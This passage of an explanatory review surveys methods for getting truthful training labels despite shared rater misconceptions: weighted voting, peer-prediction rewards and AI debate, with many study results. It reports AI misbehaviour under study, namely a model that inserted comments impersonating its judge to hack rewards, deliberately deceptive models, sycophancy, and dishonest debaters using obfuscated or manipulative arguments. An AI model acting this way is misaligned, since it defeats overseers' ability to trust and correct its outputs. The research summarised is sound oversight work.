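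Ai and colleagues' own method estimates each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, then applies the logarithmic weights. They tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, using only the questions on which at least two of four models had picked the same wrong answer. Weighting the votes raised accuracy from 17.2% under majority vote to 24.8%, but three-quarters of the labels were still wrong.

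Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report in *Consensus is Not Verification* that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy across five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation of a single answer. The models often agreed because they had made the same mistake, according to *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a summary on the ICML conference website.

When a panel is unanimously wrong, no rule based on its votes can recover the right answer, because no member gave it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel of four models from different companies that was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 very hard science questions. The researchers inspected the six questions and excluded two. On the other four, the models had all relied on the same convention or rule of thumb. The panel was not unanimously wrong on any of 530 mathematics problems.

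### Training on surprise and predictability

Some researchers have turned these ideas into rewards for training. They build on peer prediction, a family of methods that pay people for honest answers when nobody can check the truth, by comparing each person's answer with other people's. The best-known version is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec published in 2004. Most of its score for an answer $k$ is

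$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave that answer and $\bar{y}_k$ is a geometric average of the shares they predicted. People also earn points for accurate predictions. With the idealised raters in the Philadelphia example, this part of the score is about 0.62 for a person who says no and −0.19 for one who says yes.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used this score to train a language model. For each true-or-false question, they sampled a group of answers from the model, each with a prediction of how the group would split, and used the formula to reward the answers. They used no human labels. After training, the model reversed 4% of its answers under pressure from the user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

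This remedies only sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the score depends on what the model believes, not on what is true. If a model has learned a myth as fact, most of its answers will repeat it, and training on their agreement adds no outside evidence against it. They also cite a more hopeful result. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that surprisingly likely answers were more truthful on TruthfulQA, which does consist largely of misconceptions.

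Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward an answer for helping to predict other models' answers. A third model, which can be small and weak, estimates the probability of the target's answer $A_t$ before and after it reads the source's answer $A_s$. The source earns

$$\ln P(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P(A_t)$$

The researchers used these scores to choose the better and worse answers in 120,000 training pairs, then used the pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model that had earlier been made deceptive. Training restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, even when the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary AI judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

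Their theorem guarantees that reporting what one believes is a good strategy when others do the same, so someone who honestly believes a myth will report it. Suppose three of four models repeat a myth and one corrects it. The predicting model first gives each answer a 50% chance, and after reading any answer it gives an 80% chance that the next model will agree. Scored against the other three, each answer that repeats the myth gets a total of about 0.02 and the correction gets −2.75, so training would favour the myth.

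A more detailed correction might reverse this. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong. If the correction included the fact that most people believe the myth, and the predicting model therefore assigned each of the others an 80% probability of repeating it, the correction would score 1.41 and win. As with the surprisingly popular rule, the outcome depends on whether the informed party knows about the error and reveals how common it is.

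### Trials on preference data

Researchers have applied weighting by agreement to preference data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator from conflicting choices, following Dawid and Skene, and uses the results to weight the data during training. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) cites several related projects, including one from 2026 that learns rewards and workers' reliability together. These methods should help with spam and carelessness, but they infer the "true" preference from the votes, so they can treat a rater who rejects a popular myth as less reliable.

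Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency instead. They would multiply each rater's contribution to the reward model's loss by a reliability score, based on whether the rater gives the same verdict on another day, under different wording, or with the answers in a different order. This has the same weakness as auditing raters for consistency, because a rater who consistently believes a myth still gets a high score.

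Ai and colleagues tested their weighting on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The weighted vote of their four models matched the dataset's preferred answer 73.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote. GPT-4 made the dataset's original judgements, so the result measures agreement with another AI model, not factual accuracy. The researchers did not train a reward model on the resulting labels.

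No published study seems to have asked human raters to predict other raters' choices between two chatbot answers, relabelled the pairs using the surprisingly popular rule, and trained a reward model on the result. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using their dataset to train reward models, but it contains rankings of countries, films and paintings, not chatbot answers.

Collecting the predictions would not be very expensive. In Prelec and colleagues' trivia study, workers took an average of 17 seconds to give an answer, a confidence rating and a prediction, so the 39 workers together spent about 11 minutes on each statement. Specialists in Huang and colleagues' study needed 25 minutes per claim and cost more per minute, though the claims were much harder.

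The rule suits truth labels better than preference labels. When raters choose between a blunt answer and a warm one, there may be no fact for an informed minority to know. If 55% of raters preferred the warm answer but predicted, on average, that 60% would, the rule would record a preference for the blunt one. A developer would therefore have to ask raters separately whether each answer is true and apply the rule only to their replies to that question.

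## Letting two AI systems argue before a human judge

Weighting raters' votes works only if someone on the panel already knows the answer, and few people know the truth about the most popular myths. A developer could instead try to change raters' minds before they decide. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge (usually a person) reads the exchange and picks the answer that seems right.

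### The proposal and the claim behind it

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two copies of a model each state an answer, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and that copy wins while the other loses. After training, the developer can ask for an answer without running the debate.

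"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until it reaches a statement simple enough for the judge to assess, so the judge doesn't have to weigh every fact about both places.

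The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training will favour honesty. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could settle whether the claim holds. In their own first experiment, the judge was an image classifier rather than a human. Two programs argued for different digits by taking turns choosing pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, and the classifier saw only the six pixels they chose. It picked the right digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. But the classifier had been trained on correctly labelled digits, so the experiment did not test whether debate can overcome a judge's existing misconceptions.

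A judge who already believes the lie is a harder case, and Irving and colleagues list it first among their reasons to worry. The honest debater's rebuttal may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Most judges have seen the sun look redder at sunset, when its light crosses more air, so the honest debater can use that in an argument about the sun's colour. An argument about learning styles has to cite experiments, and a teacher who feels that matching lessons to styles works may doubt the experiments instead of the belief. Debate therefore needs an honest debater who can find something the judge accepts that conflicts with the false belief, and a judge who will then give up that belief.

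Formal guarantees don't remove this requirement. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle very hard questions when the judge is a reliable program. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), later proofs that include people define what is correct by those people's judgements. Irving and colleagues also suggested practical remedies, including better instructions, training for judges and a majority vote of several judges. The vote helps against a popular myth only if the debate has first persuaded more than half of the judges that the myth is false.

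### Debates about COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), is the closest test of debate on judges with strong prior beliefs. They screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 true-or-false claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

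Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence rating, then went through three rounds with GPT-4o. In a debate, one copy argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. In a consultancy, which served as the comparison, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer. In both procedures, judges could question the AI systems, which had relevant sources to cite. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

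Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The evidence that debate's advantage differed between the two groups was also weak (p = 0.13).

The percentages that Rahman and colleagues report imply these numbers of sessions:

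| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Began right, ended wrong | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Began wrong, ended right | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |

Debate's whole advantage over consultancy thus came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, but they corrected a wrong answer about equally often, in 36 of 83 debates and 35 of 83 consultancies.

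Judges were less likely to give up a wrong answer when they were confident in it. Of the judges who began wrong and less than 40% confident, 61.5% switched to the right answer after a debate. Among those at least 70% confident, only 33.3% did. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of judges this confident. The difference between debate and consultancy wasn't significant (p = 0.29), but it doesn't support the hope that debate is especially good at correcting entrenched beliefs. One possible reason is that a debate always includes a competent defence of the judge's existing view. When a consultant argued against a judge's mistake, 74.7% of judges gave it up.

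The consultancy figures also depend heavily on how often the consultant argued for the wrong answer, which it did in 230 of the 448 sessions. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when it argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. At these rates, a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would have left judges more accurate than debate did. The chatbots in Koopman and Zuccon's study rejected 76–92% of popular psychology myths when asked directly, so for well-known myths, judges might be more accurate with a single AI adviser that argues for its own answer than with a debate. But they would usually accept any myths the adviser had learned.

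### How large a false majority could debate overturn?

Suppose 60% of a rater pool strongly believes a myth, and everyone reads a debate about it. If a third of the believers change their minds, as strongly confident judges did in Rahman and colleagues' study, and 13.1% of those who rejected the myth are misled, about 55% of the pool will be right. A majority vote of five raters would then be right 59% of the time, up from 32% without the debate. At these rates, debate could produce a correct majority even if up to about 69% of the pool believed the myth at first.

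Debate would usually fail to correct the consensus label for the learning-styles claim, which 93% endorsed in Macdonald and colleagues' survey, because only about 37% of the pool would reject the claim afterward. Debate could still help if the developer trained on individual votes, since the reward gap would fall from about 2.6 points to 0.5. Taking a majority vote first would lose much of that improvement.

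These figures apply average rates to a single myth, and real myths probably vary a lot. A debate might change nearly everyone's mind about the sun but hardly anyone's about learning styles. Judges also got 61–63% of the COVID-19 claims right before any help, so the claims were not mainly popular misconceptions. General outlook made little difference at the start of the debate sessions, where mainstream judges began at 64.2% and sceptical ones at 62.0%. No published trial seems to have tested debate with human judges on myths that surveys show most people believe.

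### Hidden texts and general knowledge

Debate has done best when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. A tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help.

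Earlier experiments on the same reading test were less successful. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that in previous studies, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. The paper's own longer debates helped judges when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4.

These judges hadn't read the story being debated, so they had no firm beliefs about its plot to unlearn and a strong reason to rely on the debaters. A person who thinks they already know what colour the sun is has less reason to listen to debaters.

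Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including TruthfulQA, with AI models as the judges. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. But where the judge and debaters had the same information, as on TruthfulQA, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better after a debate than when they answered the question directly, and the weakest judge did worse. Consultancy is a weak baseline, as the researchers acknowledge, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

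They therefore also tested the AI system when it argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the tasks without a hidden text or images, it chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges who heard it argue alone were about as convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one. When it faced an opponent, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. This suggests that if a developer trusts the AI on most questions, debate helps little on those and most on the few where the AI has learned a falsehood.

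### Judges who begin with the wrong idea

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and balanced the groups so that about half began with a false general belief. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who thought supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed might read a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. It had no information about the judge's beliefs and no privileged access to the answer.

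Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) but barely changed after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is real but easy to overrate. The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so judges who only became unsure and guessed again would have improved by almost nine points. With only about 90 judges, 57.6% is also not clearly above chance.

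Carro and colleagues then asked a different group of judges about a fact related to the one debated. This group ended at 58.4%, close to the first group's score, but again not significantly above chance. If the effect is real, one good debate about a misconception could improve training labels on several questions that depend on it.

Combining the judges' verdicts after the debate raised accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not raise it further. After the debate, confidence was a fairly good guide to accuracy. Judges who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all the judges in that analysis. Confidence may be a worse guide on deeply misleading questions, where Koriat found that the more confident person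 was usually wrong. Unfamiliar technologies are an easier test, because few people have spent years believing something false about them.

### AI judges with human-like beliefs

Human judges are slow, so Rahman and colleagues tried using GPT-4o as a judge, assigning it the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. These AI judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate when the debaters knew the assigned profile and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o with no profile scored 69.8%, about the same as people. But AI judges with profiles agreed with the matching person's verdict in only about two-thirds of debates, no more often than those without. Their higher accuracy therefore shows little about how a person with those beliefs would judge.

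Carro and colleagues got far worse results when they instructed AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. These are the shares of correct answers those judges gave:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 11% to 21% after consultancy. Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three. When most of the judges on a panel, all copies of one model, had the same false belief, a majority vote kept the error.

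A model instructed to believe something may behave quite differently from one that learned the falsehood in training. The judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it for strong enough reasons, so some may have been following the first instruction. When no belief was assigned, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

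### Debate as a source of labels and rewards

Most of these experiments measured whether a judge picked the right answer, but didn't train a model on the verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to labelling training data. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model labelled the solution correct or incorrect.

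Debate clearly improved the labels over consultancy for three of five model combinations and had no effect for the other two. Where it helped, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. These two conditions may explain why debate helped, though five combinations are too few to be sure. The explanation suggests that debate is weak on popular myths, because a critic that has learned the same myth as the first model will agree with it.

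In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model, acting as judge, decided whether each answer was right, and its verdicts served as the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, its approval kept rising while the actual accuracy of the answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The trained model had learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge.

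The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more, because a developer without the true answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

This is good evidence that debate can resist optimisation pressure, at least in mathematics, where the judge can check a disputed step and has no reason to favour one wrong answer over another. Kenton and colleagues warn that where truth is harder to check, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or sycophantic arguments from sound ones, though they did not test shared misconceptions.

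### When persuasion or fluency wins

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, although rewarding debaters for winning might teach them to persuade instead of to tell the truth. The researchers varied persuasiveness by using different models and by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince. Greater persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. More persuasive consultants, who argued without an opponent, made judges less accurate.

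Khan and colleagues point out that this relied on verified quotations. Without them, the dishonest debater could have invented a different story. On general-knowledge questions, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no clear evidence that the honest side's advantage grew with the debaters' skill. A quotation tool would also give less protection against a popular myth, because it checks only that a passage exists, and the dishonest side can usually find real passages that repeat the myth.

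Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a subtler problem, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater offers a long chain of reasoning that contains an error, and even an equally capable opponent can't find it efficiently. This is probably a bigger danger in advanced research than in debates about familiar myths, whose errors people have already found and explained.

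Judges may also reward good writing, as raters sometimes do when they choose a persuasive false answer over a correction. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people and debates about who was guilty in four detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or rely on an early impression, while keeping to the facts of the story. Overall, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. If 55% of judges would otherwise reject a myth after a debate, a shift of that size towards the myth would leave most judges siding with it.

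The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, and they manipulated only one side in each debate. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel out. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but the speaking order was fixed within each story, so some of that gap may reflect which stories were harder.

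Developers can limit some of this. Khan and colleagues capped each debater's argument at 150 words and had AI judges read every debate in both orders. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that word limits were essential, because without them their critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. But a word limit can also stop an honest debater from explaining a subtle error.

Telling judges what to look for might help too. In Liu and colleagues' study, people who could identify the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Those who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. These are correlations, and more careful readers may have done better anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest testing a checklist that makes judges assess the evidence and the replies before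 they decide.

### The cost of judging a debate

In Rahman and colleagues' procedure, five judges would spend a combined 55 minutes on one claim, at 11 minutes per session. That is more than twice as long as Huang and colleagues' more expensive specialists needed for a harder claim. At that rate, judging debates about all 266 misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' collection would take five judges about 244 hours in total, and many of the verdicts could still be wrong. If a reference book already settles a myth, looking it up takes less time, and a search-based fact-checker can do much of the looking up.

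There are several ways to reduce the work involved. Khan and colleagues found that human judges did just as well reading a finished debate as when they could ask questions, so a whole panel can use the same transcript. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of about 100 words, so most people can read a debate in a few minutes. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave their AI judges nearly all the benefit of a longer debate, although they did not test this with people.

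Irving and colleagues proposed having people judge a sample of debates and training a model to predict their verdicts on the rest. That would make debate practical at the scale of ordinary preference data. But this model is another reward model, and if most judges still believe a myth after the debate, it will learn to favour the side that defends the myth.
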